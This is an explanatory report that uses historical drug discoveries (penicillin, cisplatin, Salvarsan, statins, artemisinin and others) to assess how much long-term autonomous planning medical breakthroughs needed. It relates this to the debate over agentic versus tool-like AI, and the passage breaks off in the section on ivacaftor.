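# How Much Long-Term Autonomous Planning Did Past Medical Breakthroughs Require?

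## What is being asked, and how a treatment comes to exist

Drug discovery is the search for a substance that might treat a disease. Drug development is the later work of testing the substance in animals and people, learning to make it reliably, and winning a regulator's permission to sell it. Together they often take a decade or more. Some people have succeeded by following up an accident, others by testing thousands of chemicals, and others by working towards one goal for most of a career.

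The amount of long-term planning behind past medical breakthroughs matters to a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Some AI developers say that curing disease requires AI that works like an independent scientist. Critics say that safer tools, which make predictions and answer questions but pursue no goals of their own, would be enough for most of the work.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the developers' case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "virtual biologist" that takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, designs experiments, and directs lab robots or people to run them. He argues partly from history, saying that a handful of discoveries, made by very few researchers, has driven most progress in biology. Anthropic also makes a more modest case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard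 Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), the company's partner laboratories use AI agents for the analysis, annotation and coordination that fill the time between discoveries.

On the other side, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that society should prevent the development of autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, and build powerful, trustworthy tools instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the claim most relevant to medicine, that an AI can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. It proposes a goal-free "Scientist AI" to do both. The physician Emilia Javorsky, discussing her own essay in IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), points to obstacles of another kind, such as patient data that nobody collected.

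Past cases can show how much planning the work needed, and they give some evidence of how much of that planning an AI would have to do. These two amounts can differ. For example, a treatment may have taken ten years of determined planning, all of which people could do again with the help of a good question-answering machine. Past cases cannot show what a future system will be able to do.

### From an idea to a patient

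Researchers usually start with a hypothesis about the disease. They pick a target, meaning a gene, protein, microbe or bodily process that a treatment could affect, and propose that blocking or activating it would help patients. *Understand The R&D Process*, by the US research centre NCATS, says there is no set way to pick a target "beyond an educated guess". Researchers then validate the target by gathering evidence that changing it would change the disease. At this stage they are deciding where to look for a treatment, and they may not discover a wrong choice for years.

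The next step is to find a candidate drug. Researchers can screen for one by running the same test on many substances and keeping those that pass, and robots can now run millions of these tests. Researchers can also design a molecule to fit the target, or try an existing drug that turns out to affect it. They don't always need to start with a target. The 2020 review *Mechanisms of Action for Small Molecules Revealed by Structural Biology* describes phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for a useful effect in living cells and may learn only afterwards which molecule the drug acts on.

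Companies have to choose a route to a treatment, and O'Connor (1993), in *Rational drug design, medicinal chemistry, planned serendipity and the impact of automation*, describes a case in which they tried three at once. Researchers first reported endothelin, a natural substance that raises blood pressure, in 1988. Medicinal chemists made variants of it and learned little of use. Rational designers wanted to work from an X-ray structure of its receptor, the protein it binds to, but nobody had crystallised the receptor when O'Connor wrote. Screening teams tested whatever they had, and in May 1991 a Merck laboratory in Tokyo reported a blocker from a fermentation broth. O'Connor worked for a firm that was also screening, and the paper partly argues for screening, but the blocker did then give the medicinal chemists something to improve.

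That improvement is called optimisation. Chemists make an altered version of the molecule, test it, and use the result to choose the next change. The review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* lists what they are trying to improve: how tightly the molecule binds, whether it affects other proteins, whether it dissolves, and how the body absorbs and removes it. One programme that O'Connor describes began with asperlicin, a weak natural compound that the gut did not absorb, and ended with a compound that patients could take by mouth and that was 16,000 times as potent. Chemists have to decide which flaw to fix first and when a molecule is good enough to stop.

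Animal tests determine whether the first human dose is a reasonable risk. *Drug Approval*, a fictional case study from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a small company with a diabetes pill, lists the minimum tests: toxicity studies in two species, checks on the heart, brain, lungs, liver and kidneys, and a test for genetic damage. The company sends the results to the FDA with its manufacturing details and its plan for the first trial, then waits 30 days. The FDA can let the trial go ahead or impose a "clinical hold", which requires the company to supply more data or change the plan.

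Trials in people come in three phases, for which the FDA's *Step 3* gives typical figures.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit; learn more about side effects | About 33% |
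| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Establish benefit; detect rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rough rates leave six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1. Before each trial, its designers decide who may take part, how many people they need, what dose to give, what to compare the drug with, and what to measure. The biggest choices come between phases 2 and 3, when the company proposes a dose, a patient population and a main measure of success, and the FDA comments. Some choices have to be made years before their consequences appear. Since 2008 the FDA has wanted evidence that a new diabetes drug does not raise the risk of heart disease unacceptably, so the fictional company needs an independent committee to review heart problems throughout phases 2 and 3.

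The developer submits all of this to the FDA in an application for approval, and reviewers judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether the labelling is right. A standard review of a new drug takes 12 months and a priority review takes eight. The FDA may ask for further studies. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* notes that the developer then has to decide whether to continue.

Manufacturing starts much earlier than most summaries suggest by listing it last. To request a first human trial, a company must already describe how it makes the drug, how stable the drug is and what impurities it contains. By approval, the company must have settled on methods that produce the same drug in every batch.

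In the case study, discovery and animal work take three to six years, trials take six or seven, and review takes six to twelve months. One of its characters calls this process "a logical path with clear milestones". That fairly describes the order of events, so a developer does not have to invent the overall plan. But the milestones only specify what kind of evidence is needed by each stage. When a drug fails at one of them, someone has to decide whether to change the molecule, the dose, the patients or the disease, or to give up.

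### Agency, autonomy and planning horizon

The terms in the AI dispute are not well defined. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". Among the leading companies, OpenAI stresses doing tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic stresses a model's control over its own process and tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats autonomy as one component of agency, but for medical history it is more useful to treat autonomy and agency separately.

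Agency is choosing and carrying out actions to reach a goal, and changing the plan when it isn't working. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving or directing each step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the example of a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, which has little agency and a lot of autonomy. A system with many tools has more agency, but it has less autonomy if it stops to ask its user before acting. They also argue that developers choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities.

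The planning horizon is how long one person, team or system pursues a single goal, and how many dependent decisions they make along the way. Both measures matter, because a team that waits four years for a trial result spends a long time but makes few decisions. The horizon can also be much shorter than the research as a whole, since a line of research may pass from group to group for fifty years without anyone pursuing the final goal for more than five.

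Intelligence is distinct from all of this. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant yet cannot act on the world. Persistence is also distinct. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates forming a goal, planning and adapting, and sticking with the goal, and warns that skill at short tasks does not automatically bring the persistence needed for long ones. A researcher who persists without replanning just repeats the failed experiment. Sometimes the work continues but its goal changes. Tamoxifen began as a failed contraceptive and became a leading breast cancer drug, and Zarros and Tansey (2019), in *Pharmaceutical Innovation After World War II*, single out Arthur Walpole of the British company ICI for his part in that change.

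Luck also plays a part. Serendipity is a chance event together with an observer able to see what it means. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, sorted well over a hundred reported examples by whether the researchers were looking for something in particular, and whether they solved that problem or another one. Some researchers found by accident exactly what they were looking for. Charles Goodyear, for example, had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur accidentally touched a hot stove.

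Luck can also come at the start, before the planning. A chance observation supplies a hypothesis or, at best, a candidate molecule. Someone still has to make the molecule safe, find the dose, recruit the patients and build the factory. So "discovered by accident" mostly describes the first stage of a treatment's history.

We can tell whether a person or an AI is doing the long-term planning by looking at who chooses the next step. At the lowest of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, the user does the long-term planning and the AI helps on request, even if it could have drawn up a plan itself. Amodei's virtual biologist, by contrast, might plan the research without doing any lab work itself, telling people which experiments to run as a professor tells graduate students.

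Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could easily turn their question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out its answers, and feeding back the results.

### Four questions for each case

The following checklist is a device of this report, not an established scale. It asks the same four things of every treatment:

1. Had someone fixed the goal beforehand?
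2. How long did one planner, whether a person or a team, hold that goal?
3. How often did the planner change the plan after a failure?
4. Could someone have put each step as a bounded question to an outside expert?

The first three measure how much planning the work needed. The fourth is about how much of that planning an AI would have to do, and it needs a strict reading. "Which of these ten molecules is least likely to harm the liver?" is a bounded question, but "What should we do next?" is not, because whoever answers it has taken over the planning. The question must also be one that people could have asked at the time. Almost any discovery can be divided into bounded questions in hindsight, but much of the original difficulty was knowing which ones to ask.

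Discovery and development get separate ratings. Low means that nobody had to pursue the goal for more than a few months, or that most of the work followed a fixed procedure. Medium means that people pursued the goal for a year or more under a plan that needed few changes. High means that one person or team pursued the goal for years, through failures that forced them to make new plans. These ratings are judgements based on stories that are not always reliable. The sociologist Robert Merton, whose archive Yaqub used, thought that many anecdotes of lucky discovery were exaggerated, understated or legendary.

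In an invented example, a university laboratory is using a dye to trace nerves in mice when a student notices that the dyed mice have stopped scratching their irritated skin. Nobody there was looking for an itch treatment. A few weeks of repeat tests confirm the effect, and a small company takes over to develop a pill. The liver destroys the dye within minutes, so the company's chemists spend two years on variants. The best one damages dogs' kidneys, and the team starts again with a different family of molecules. The first phase 2 trial shows no benefit overall, though patients whose itching comes from liver disease seem to improve. A second trial in those patients alone succeeds, and so does phase 3. Then the factory's first large batches crystallise in the wrong form, and fixing this takes another year. The same team has pursued the same goal for eleven years, from the company's first day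 to the drug's approval.

Discovery rates low because it involved no goal, no long pursuit and no failed plan, while development rates high. The answer to the fourth question is mixed. An outside chemist could have predicted which variants would survive the liver, or suggested why the crystals had changed, without knowing the company's strategy. A statistician could have estimated the second trial's chance of success. But people had to decide that those odds justified several more years and a great deal of money. The low rating for discovery also doesn't mean that a machine that answered questions perfectly would have found the itch treatment in the student's place, since nobody had any reason to ask about the dye until the mice stopped scratching.

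## Treatments found by chance observation

Real chance discoveries follow much the same course as the invented itch drug. Something unexpected happens, and someone notices it instead of dismissing it. That person or someone else guesses that its cause might treat a disease. Someone then tests the guess deliberately and, if the test succeeds, development begins. Only the first step happens by luck, and people have to carry out the other four, sometimes years apart. By one estimate, serendipity contributed to about 24% of marketed drugs.

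### Penicillin: the plate

By the usual account, the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to St Mary's Hospital in London on 3 September 1928 and began sorting through old culture dishes of staphylococci, the bacteria that cause boils and abscesses. Mould had contaminated one dish, and the bacteria around it had disappeared. Fleming grew more of the mould, found that its fluid killed many dangerous bacteria, and named the active substance penicillin.

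The details of Fleming's discovery are doubtful. Blake's *The Penicillin Myth* (2025) explains that penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls while they grow, so it barely affects a colony that has already formed. Later researchers put pure penicillin on grown colonies and saw no effect. Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department, began investigating in 1964. He could reproduce Fleming's dish if the mould and the bacteria arrived together and the dish then stood outside the incubator, below 20 °C, for four or five days, which gave the mould a head start. Hare learned from old weather reports that a cold spell had begun on 28 July 1928, in time for Fleming's holiday. On this account, the discovery required the right spore to land on a dish that Fleming then forgot to incubate during a cold spell.

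The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein proposed a version that requires much less luck. Fleming had earlier discovered lysozyme, an antibacterial enzyme, and his team had spent six years testing for it in whatever they could get, from egg white to the tears of zoo animals. Root-Bernstein thinks Fleming put the mould through the same routine test and was surprised when it stopped a bacterium that lysozyme does not harm. Fleming's first notebook entry on the mould, dated 30 October, describes a planned experiment, not a spoiled dish. Blake finds this version more likely, but he told a reader of Asimov Press that he could not access the notebooks and so had relied on Hare's and Root-Bernstein's books.

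On either version, chance gave Fleming an unusual mould. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that only one other strain among the 1,000 *Penicillium* strains collected by the American mould expert Charles Thom made penicillin. But other people had similar luck and did little with it. Hare recalled that he and his colleagues glanced at Fleming's dish and forgot about it. A few years earlier, André Gratia and Sara Dath in Brussels had found a mould that stopped the anthrax bacterium from growing, but few people took any interest in the finding, and the samples were lost.

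### A decade in which little followed

Fleming published his findings in June 1929. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, he mentioned treating patients only in passing, and penicillin at first seemed useful mainly in the laboratory, for separating one kind of bacteria from another. His assistants could not isolate the substance, which broke down easily, and the London biochemist Harold Raistrick also failed. *C.G. Paine and the Earliest Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy* (Wainwright and Swan, 1986) describes a few patients who did benefit in about 1930, when Paine, a Sheffield pathologist, cured their eye infections with crude mould fluid. He did not publish the results and moved on to other work.

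Within about two years of the lucky event, Fleming had published a paper and was sending the mould to anyone who asked, and a handful of patients had been cured. Ten years later there was still no medicine, which is strong evidence that the accident was only a small part of what patients needed. But a lack of persistence does not explain the whole delay. Gerberi (2024), in *Alexander Fleming*, points out that Fleming had no chemistry laboratory. Gaynes adds that doctors had largely lost hope of killing bacteria inside the body with drugs until the sulfa drugs of the mid-1930s showed it was possible.

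### Oxford makes it a drug

Ernst Chain, a biochemist in Howard Florey's department at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper while reading about natural antibacterial substances. By luck, Florey's predecessor had obtained Fleming's mould for an unrelated project, and it was still growing in the same building. Chain later said that they had not thought of medical use at the start. Florey did mention the possibility when he applied for money, and the Rockefeller Foundation promised $5,000 a year for five years.

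The first problem was extracting the penicillin. *Further Observations on Penicillin* (Abraham, Chain and colleagues, 1941) reports that the team could grow the mould using a recipe that Raistrick's group had published in 1932. They acidified the fluid so that the penicillin would move into a solvent, and kept everything near freezing because penicillin breaks down in acid. Fleming's assistants had got about this far, but could not recover the penicillin from the solvent. Norman Heatley reasoned that if acid moved penicillin out of water, alkali might move it back in. This worked, and freeze-drying then left a brown powder.

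On 25 May 1940 Florey infected eight mice with deadly streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. By early the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the other four were alive. In July the team repeated the test with 50 mice. All 25 untreated mice died within 16 hours, while 24 of the 25 treated mice were alive ten days later. Using mice was fortunate, since penicillin is toxic to guinea pigs.

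A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse, so treating people required far more penicillin. According to the American Chemical Society, laboratory staff grew mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins to produce up to 500 litres of fluid a week. In February 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe facial infection. He improved within days, but the penicillin ran out, even though the team recovered some from his urine, and he died in March. Florey switched to treating mainly children, who needed smaller doses. British drug companies were too busy with the war to make enough penicillin, so in late June Florey and Heatley left for the United States.

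### American production

They took the mould to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Andrew Moyer, who worked there, raised the yield by changing the sugar in the mould's food, and then raised it tenfold by adding corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making. Adding the liquor was routine, because the laboratory had been trying to find a use for it and added it to nearly everything it fermented.

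Researchers next tried to grow the mould throughout deep tanks instead of on the surface of shallow trays, but Fleming's strain made only traces of penicillin when submerged, so Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria began testing other strains. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *The Enduring Mystery of “Moldy Mary”* describes how the US Army collected several thousand moulds for them from around the world. The best one came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market and made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Researchers at the Carnegie Institution used X-rays to produce a mutant that doubled this yield, to 300 milligrams per litre. The University of Wisconsin then used ultraviolet light to raise it to as much as 550. Finding the cantaloupe was lucky, but it mattered only because Raper had organised a search and had a test ready.

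A US government committee under Alfred Newton Richards, an old friend of Florey's, began bringing drug companies together in October 1941 and arranged for them to share results. By March 1942 there was only enough American penicillin to treat one patient, and by June there was enough for ten more. In 1943 the War Production Board looked at more than 175 companies and chose 21 to make the drug. Their engineers had to stop the tanks from foaming, keep them cool, and prevent losses during purification, which could reach two-thirds of the penicillin. Pfizer opened the first large deep-tank plant on 1 March 1944.

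American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. At roughly a million units per patient, that was enough to treat about 21,000 patients in 1943 and nearly seven million in 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949.

Gaynes also describes a yeast company in the occupied Netherlands that made penicillin in secret. It obtained moulds from a Dutch collection in January 1944, found a good producer among 18 strains, and was growing it in milk bottles by July. The company had experience with fermentation, and that summer it received a Swiss journal article describing the Allies' methods. Even so, its speed suggests that the main thing missing in the 1930s was a capable team that thought penicillin was worth the effort.

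### Three other starting points

**Cisplatin** came out of an experiment on electric fields. In the early 1960s Barnett Rosenberg, a biophysicist at Michigan State University, wondered whether these fields affect cell division, because a dividing cell looked to him like iron filings around a magnet. He ran a current through a culture of bacteria, using platinum electrodes because platinum rarely reacts with anything. The bacteria stopped dividing but kept growing, forming threads up to 300 times their normal length.

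This seemed to confirm Rosenberg's idea. But he and his colleagues spent about two years looking for the cause, and found that the electric field was only indirectly responsible. Platinum from the electrodes had reacted with salts in the culture to form compounds including cisplatin, which chemists had known since 1845. Rosenberg guessed that a compound that stopped bacteria dividing might stop tumours too, and in 1968 cisplatin worked in mice. In early human trials it badly damaged the kidneys, until doctors learned to protect them with large amounts of fluid. Lawrence Einhorn at Indiana University then combined it with two other drugs to treat advanced testicular cancer, and most patients went into complete remission. The FDA approved cisplatin in 1978.

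**Iproniazid** was a tuberculosis drug. In 1952 doctors at a hospital on Staten Island, New York, saw that patients taking it became unusually cheerful and energetic. Isoniazid, a related drug that also worked against tuberculosis, had a weaker effect on mood, which suggested that recovery alone did not explain the change. In the same year the biochemist Ernst Zeller found that iproniazid blocks monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down some of the brain's signalling chemicals. Few psychiatrists followed this up until 1957, when Nathan Kline and colleagues reported that iproniazid helped depressed patients. The drug was already on sale, so Kline needed no new molecule or factory, and doctors were soon prescribing it widely for depression. It left the US market in 1961 because it damaged some patients' livers, but by then chemists had developed other drugs that block the same enzyme.

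Pfizer's researchers designed **sildenafil**, sold as Viagra, to treat high blood pressure and angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart) by blocking an enzyme called PDE5. It worked poorly, and the company was close to ending the programme when men in the trials reported more erections. Ian Osterloh, who worked on the drug, recalled that nobody at the time thought this was great news. But other laboratories were then showing that erections depend on nitric oxide, a chemical signal that PDE5 cuts short, and this gave Pfizer a reason to believe the reports. The company invested in trials for impotence in 1993, and the FDA approved the drug in 1998.

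The table applies the four questions to each case.

| | Penicillin | Cisplatin | Iproniazid | Sildenafil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal fixed beforehand? | Not by Fleming; at Oxford, clearly medical from 1940 | No | No, the goal was to treat tuberculosis | No, the goal was to treat heart disease |
| Longest pursuit by one planner | At least four years, by Florey's team | About two years to find the cause, then several years of trials | Probably months | About five years, by Pfizer |
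| New plans after failure | Several | One in the laboratory, one in patients | Few | One, the change of disease |
| Possible as bounded questions? | Most of the chemistry, but not the decision to restart | Most of the chemistry, but less so the idea of trying it on cancer | Yes, once someone thought of depression | Mostly |
| Planning for discovery | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Planning for development | High | Medium | Low | Medium |

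Penicillin's discovery rates low under either account of the dish, because even in Root-Bernstein's version Fleming was running one fixed test on many samples. Cisplatin's development rates only medium because different groups solved its problems and none of them had to plan the whole process. The ratings for iproniazid and sildenafil cover only the new use, because other people had already planned and made those molecules for other diseases. Sildenafil would rate higher if its rating included Pfizer's original programme.

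### Does luck make agency unnecessary?

Luck played a part in finding these drugs, but turning them into treatments still took agency. Florey's team spent years choosing what to do and changing course when something failed, and an AI that only answers questions would not have done as well. It is more plausible that the discovery alone needed no agency and that such an AI would have done as well there, but that depends on what noticing involves.

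As with the itch drug, somebody has to take an interest in the unexpected observation before a question-answering system can help. Hare and his colleagues saw Fleming's dish but had no questions about it.

However, people can set up some checks in advance and leave them running. A laboratory could photograph every dish and have software flag any that look different than expected. Trial staff already ask participants about side effects, and a program can routinely compare how often each complaint occurs in the drug and placebo groups. Such software has some autonomy but very little agency, because people decide what it checks and how to respond to its reports. People can also organise their own attention, and *Serendipity in research and development* (Thompson and Copeland, 2023) describes working practices that can make research organisations more likely to benefit from accidents.

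Monitoring can't detect anything that nobody recorded, and it also produces false alarms. If a trial tracks 100 symptoms and flags any difference that chance alone would produce one time in twenty, it will flag about five even if the drug does nothing. Fleming told an audience at Harvard that an odd result is usually "a false alarm that leads to nothing". An AI could estimate which of the five is most likely to be real, but someone would still have to decide whether to spend a year testing it.

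Sildenafil is the best evidence that monitoring can find new treatments. Men reported erections in trials that had to track side effects anyway, and the company's main difficulty was taking the reports seriously. Monitoring could also have caught iproniazid's effect on mood, but only if mood was being recorded. There was little reason to record it in a 1952 tuberculosis trial, so the discovery depended on doctors who saw their patients every day.

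The discovery of cisplatin gives some support to both sides. Software could easily have flagged bacteria 300 times their normal length, and a chemist who was asked what else might explain them would probably have thought of the electrodes. But Rosenberg first had to doubt a result that agreed with his own theory. For penicillin, the answer depends on the disputed history. If Root-Bernstein is right, Fleming was running a routine test that people could have specified in advance and given to a machine. If Hare is right, the discovery depended on Fleming's curiosity about a dish he might easily have thrown away.

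A question-answering system might have helped most during the decade after Fleming's paper. Chain found penicillin by searching the literature, and from 1929 onwards anyone could have asked the bounded question "Which known substances kill dangerous bacteria without harming animals?" A correct answer would have saved years only if the person asking had been prepared to act on it, as Florey was.

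## Treatments found by screening many candidates

Chain found penicillin by reading about a mould that someone else had discovered by chance. Screening makes that kind of search systematic, and researchers don't have to predict which substance will work.

### The steps of a screen

Researchers first choose a library, the collection of substances they will test. It may hold chemicals left over from a company's past projects, plant extracts, or broths in which microbes have grown. This choice matters because they can only find what the library contains. The first statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, came from a mould. In a speech published in the Lasker Foundation's *Endo, Akira*, the Nobel laureate Joseph Goldstein argued that no random collection of man-made chemicals, however large, would have been likely to contain anything as potent and selective. Chemists later made synthetic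 statins, but by then they had the natural ones to learn from.

Next the researchers choose the test, which can be as simple as adding each candidate to one enzyme in a tube or as complicated as giving it to a sick animal. Simple tests are cheap and fast, while tests that more closely resemble treating a patient are usually slow.

Running the test is mostly repetitive work, and machines now do much of it. According to O'Connor, Eli Lilly and the Tokyo laboratory of Bristol-Myers each tested 5,000 to 10,000 fermentation samples a year in about 1982. By 1990 Merck was reportedly testing as many as 40,000 a year, in up to 60 screens. O'Connor mainly credits a plastic plate with 96 small wells, which let people and robots handle many samples at once.

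Most of the first hits are usually false. If ten substances in a library of 100,000 work, and the test mistakenly passes one in 200 of the others, it will produce about 500 false hits and at most ten real ones. So researchers repeat the test on the hits, then run a different test to remove substances that passed for the wrong reason, such as by poisoning the cells. Chemists then start improving the best remaining substance, as they did with asperlicin.

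### Salvarsan

The German scientist Paul Ehrlich was known for staining tissues with dyes. Some dyes coloured particular microbes, so he reasoned that a chemical might attach to a microbe and kill it without harming the patient. *Drugs That Changed Society* calls this a wrong but fruitful hypothesis. By 1905 other researchers had shown that atoxyl, an arsenic compound, had some effect on trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. *The development of drugs for treatment of sleeping sickness* explains that chemists had the structure of atoxyl wrong. Ehrlich and his chief chemist, Alfred Bertheim, worked out the correct structure, which helped them make new variants. They had to make these one by one because they had no existing collection of compounds to test.

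Syphilis became a possible target in 1905, when two other German researchers identified the bacterium that causes it and grouped it with the trypanosomes. *A Review of the Reports on the Use Ehrlichs New Remedy* (Ballenger, 1910) lists two more findings that Ehrlich needed: apes and rabbits could catch syphilis, and a new blood test could usually show whether a patient was cured. Researchers could now test drugs against the bacterium in rabbits (Samuels, 1911, *Ehrlich's "606"*).

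Bertheim made the 606th preparation in 1907. According to the James Lind Library's *Paul Ehrlich and studies of the effects of dyes on infectious organisms*, two assistants tested it, decided it was useless and put it aside. Ehrlich later asked a colleague, Sahachiro Hata, to repeat the experiments, and in 1909 Hata found it better than every other drug they had tried. The number 606 counts everything made in a programme that began with other diseases, so it is not the number of drugs the laboratory tested against syphilis. Number 418, for example, went to Africa for trials against sleeping sickness.

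Ehrlich chose the test and kept the project going by ordering the second look and raising the money. *Paul Ehrlich hundred years of chemotherapy 1891 1991* describes how he won over dye manufacturers, Prussian health ministers and the Colonial Office. He also planned the first use in patients. Robert Koch's supposed tuberculosis cure had ended in disaster after unsystematic testing, so Ehrlich sent the drug to a few chosen doctors with instructions on doses and on which patients to treat. The Hoechst company began selling it as Salvarsan in 1910, and by the end of that year more than 20,000 patients had received it. Salvarsan was hard to make and had to be sealed away from air, which turned it into a more toxic substance. Ehrlich kept working on the chemistry until he reached number 914, which dissolved more easily.

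### The first statin

Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, had found a fungal enzyme that became a commercial product for clarifying wine and cider. In 1968 the company let him choose his own project. Goldstein said drug companies rarely if ever give a scientist this freedom, and that Endo had two years to use it. Endo chose cholesterol because, while working in New York, he had been struck by how many Americans had heart attacks.

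The liver makes cholesterol in about 30 steps, and an enzyme called HMG-CoA reductase controls the pace. *A historical perspective on the discovery of statins* (Endo, 2010) describes Endo's guess that some fungi would kill rival microbes with a substance that blocks this enzyme, although nobody had ever found such a substance.

Testing thousands of broths directly on HMG-CoA reductase would have cost too much, because the test used an expensive radioactive chemical, so Endo designed a cheaper test with two stages. First he added each broth to rat liver enzymes and radioactive acetate, the raw material for cholesterol, and checked whether the broth stopped the enzymes from turning the acetate into fatty substances. He then repeated the test on the successful broths with mevalonate, the product of the reductase, in place of acetate. A broth that blocked the first process but not the second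 had to be acting on a step before mevalonate, and the reductase carries out one of the few steps there.

Endo's team began the screen in April 1971. After a year and 3,800 strains of fungi, they found citrinin, which lowered cholesterol in rats but damaged their kidneys. The second hit came in the summer of 1972, from a blue-green mould on rice from a Kyoto grain shop. The mould made so little of its active substance, now called compactin, that the team needed another year to isolate it. By then they had run more than 6,000 tests.

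In 1974, Sankyo's biologists fed compactin to rats for a week, but the rats' cholesterol did not fall, so by the normal rules compactin had failed. Researchers at the British company Beecham found the same compound while looking for drugs against fungi. It didn't lower cholesterol in their rats either, and they did not develop it further as a cholesterol drug.

Endo spent two years finding out why compactin had no lasting effect on cholesterol in rats. A single dose lowered it for a few hours, but with repeated doses the rats' livers made eight to ten times as much of the enzyme, which cancelled the effect. This suggested that other animals might respond differently. In early 1976 a Sankyo pathologist, Noritoshi Kitano, let Endo try compactin on laying hens, and their cholesterol fell by half within a month. Compactin also lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Sankyo set up a formal development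 project that August, more than three years after Endo had isolated the compound.

In April 1977 toxicologists found crystals in the livers of rats on enormous doses of compactin and insisted they were toxic. Endo's team took nine months to show they were harmless cholesterol. Endo also had the drug tested in patients without the approval of his company, Sankyo. In February 1978 Akira Yamamoto, a doctor in Osaka, began giving it to an 18-year-old woman with a severe inherited form of high cholesterol. Her cholesterol fell from 1,000 to about 700 milligrams per decilitre, though she had muscle and liver problems until she stopped taking the drug. In eight more patients cholesterol fell by about 30% on average without serious side effects. Sankyo began official trials in November, and Endo left for a university at the end of the year.

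### Merck stops and restarts

Merck obtained samples of compactin from Sankyo in 1976 and had confirmed Endo's results by late 1978. American Scientist's *Statins* (2008) reports that the company then screened fungi for a statin of its own and found lovastatin in two weeks, in the eighteenth sample. Endo had needed more than a year to find the right mould. Merck's scientists had some luck, but they also knew that fungi made such a molecule and that it worked in dogs.

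Merck began giving lovastatin to people in April 1980. In August Sankyo abandoned compactin, and rumours spread that it had caused cancer in dogs. Endo thinks Sankyo could have continued, because the dogs had received about 200 times the dose a patient would need. Lovastatin is almost the same molecule as compactin, so Roy Vagelos, who then ran Merck's research, stopped the company's trials in September. He later flew to Japan to ask Sankyo for the evidence, but Sankyo would not share it.

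People outside Merck did much to restart the work. In 1981 doctors in Kanazawa reported that compactin had greatly helped patients with inherited high cholesterol. Several American doctors with similar patients then asked for lovastatin. *Statins* (Junod, 2007) describes how in July 1982 the FDA allowed two of them to run their own studies, with Merck supplying the drug and sharing its confidential file. Their patients had very high cholesterol that other treatments had not controlled, so a possible cancer risk was easier to accept. Junod, who was the FDA's historian, gives the agency a large role in the restart, while American Scientist gives more credit to Merck for concentrating on these patients, though both accounts agree that Merck had outside help.

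Merck did not apply to run its own trials until March 1984, two months after a study of 3,806 men showed that lowering cholesterol with an older drug reduced heart disease. Merck also ran new long-term studies in dogs and found no tumours. The FDA approved lovastatin in 1987, sixteen years after Endo tested his first broth.

### Artemisinin

Project 523 was a secret Chinese military programme to find a new malaria drug for North Vietnamese troops, because the parasite had become resistant to the standard one. It was named after its start date, 23 May 1967, and involved hundreds of scientists. In 1969 Tu Youyou, a researcher at the Academy of Traditional Chinese Medicine in Beijing, became head of a group looking at traditional remedies.

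By Tu's account, the group collected more than 2,000 recipes and picked out 640 that looked promising. By 1971 it had tested about 380 extracts from some 200 herbs on mice infected with a rodent form of malaria. An extract of sweet wormwood did well once but failed when the group repeated the test. Tu went back to the old texts and found a fourth-century handbook with instructions to soak the plant in cold water and wring out the juice. Most herbal recipes involved boiling, and she suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient. The group switched to extracting with ether, which boils at a much lower temperature than water, and in October 1971 an extract cleared the parasites from every mouse.

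Tu and two colleagues took the extract themselves before giving it to patients in 1972, and the group isolated artemisinin later that year. Other institutes in the project also extracted it and ran larger trials, and participants have argued about credit ever since. Chemists later made derivatives that were easier to use. Chihomvu, Ganesan and colleagues (2024), in *Phytochemicals in Drug Discovery*, describe one of them, arteether, as more stable than artemisinin and soluble in oil.

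Tu's group tested candidates on infected mice, a standard method it did not have to invent. The state set the goal and kept the project going through the Cultural Revolution, when much other research stopped. But Tu herself kept wormwood as a candidate after it had failed, by changing how the group prepared the sample.

### Ivacaftor

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus. In 1989 researchers traced it to faults in one gene, which carries the instructions for a channel that lets salt out of cells. In 1998 an American charity, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, began paying the San Diego company Aurora Biosciences to look for drugs that would make the faulty channel work. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001 and continued the search, with the foundation still contributing.

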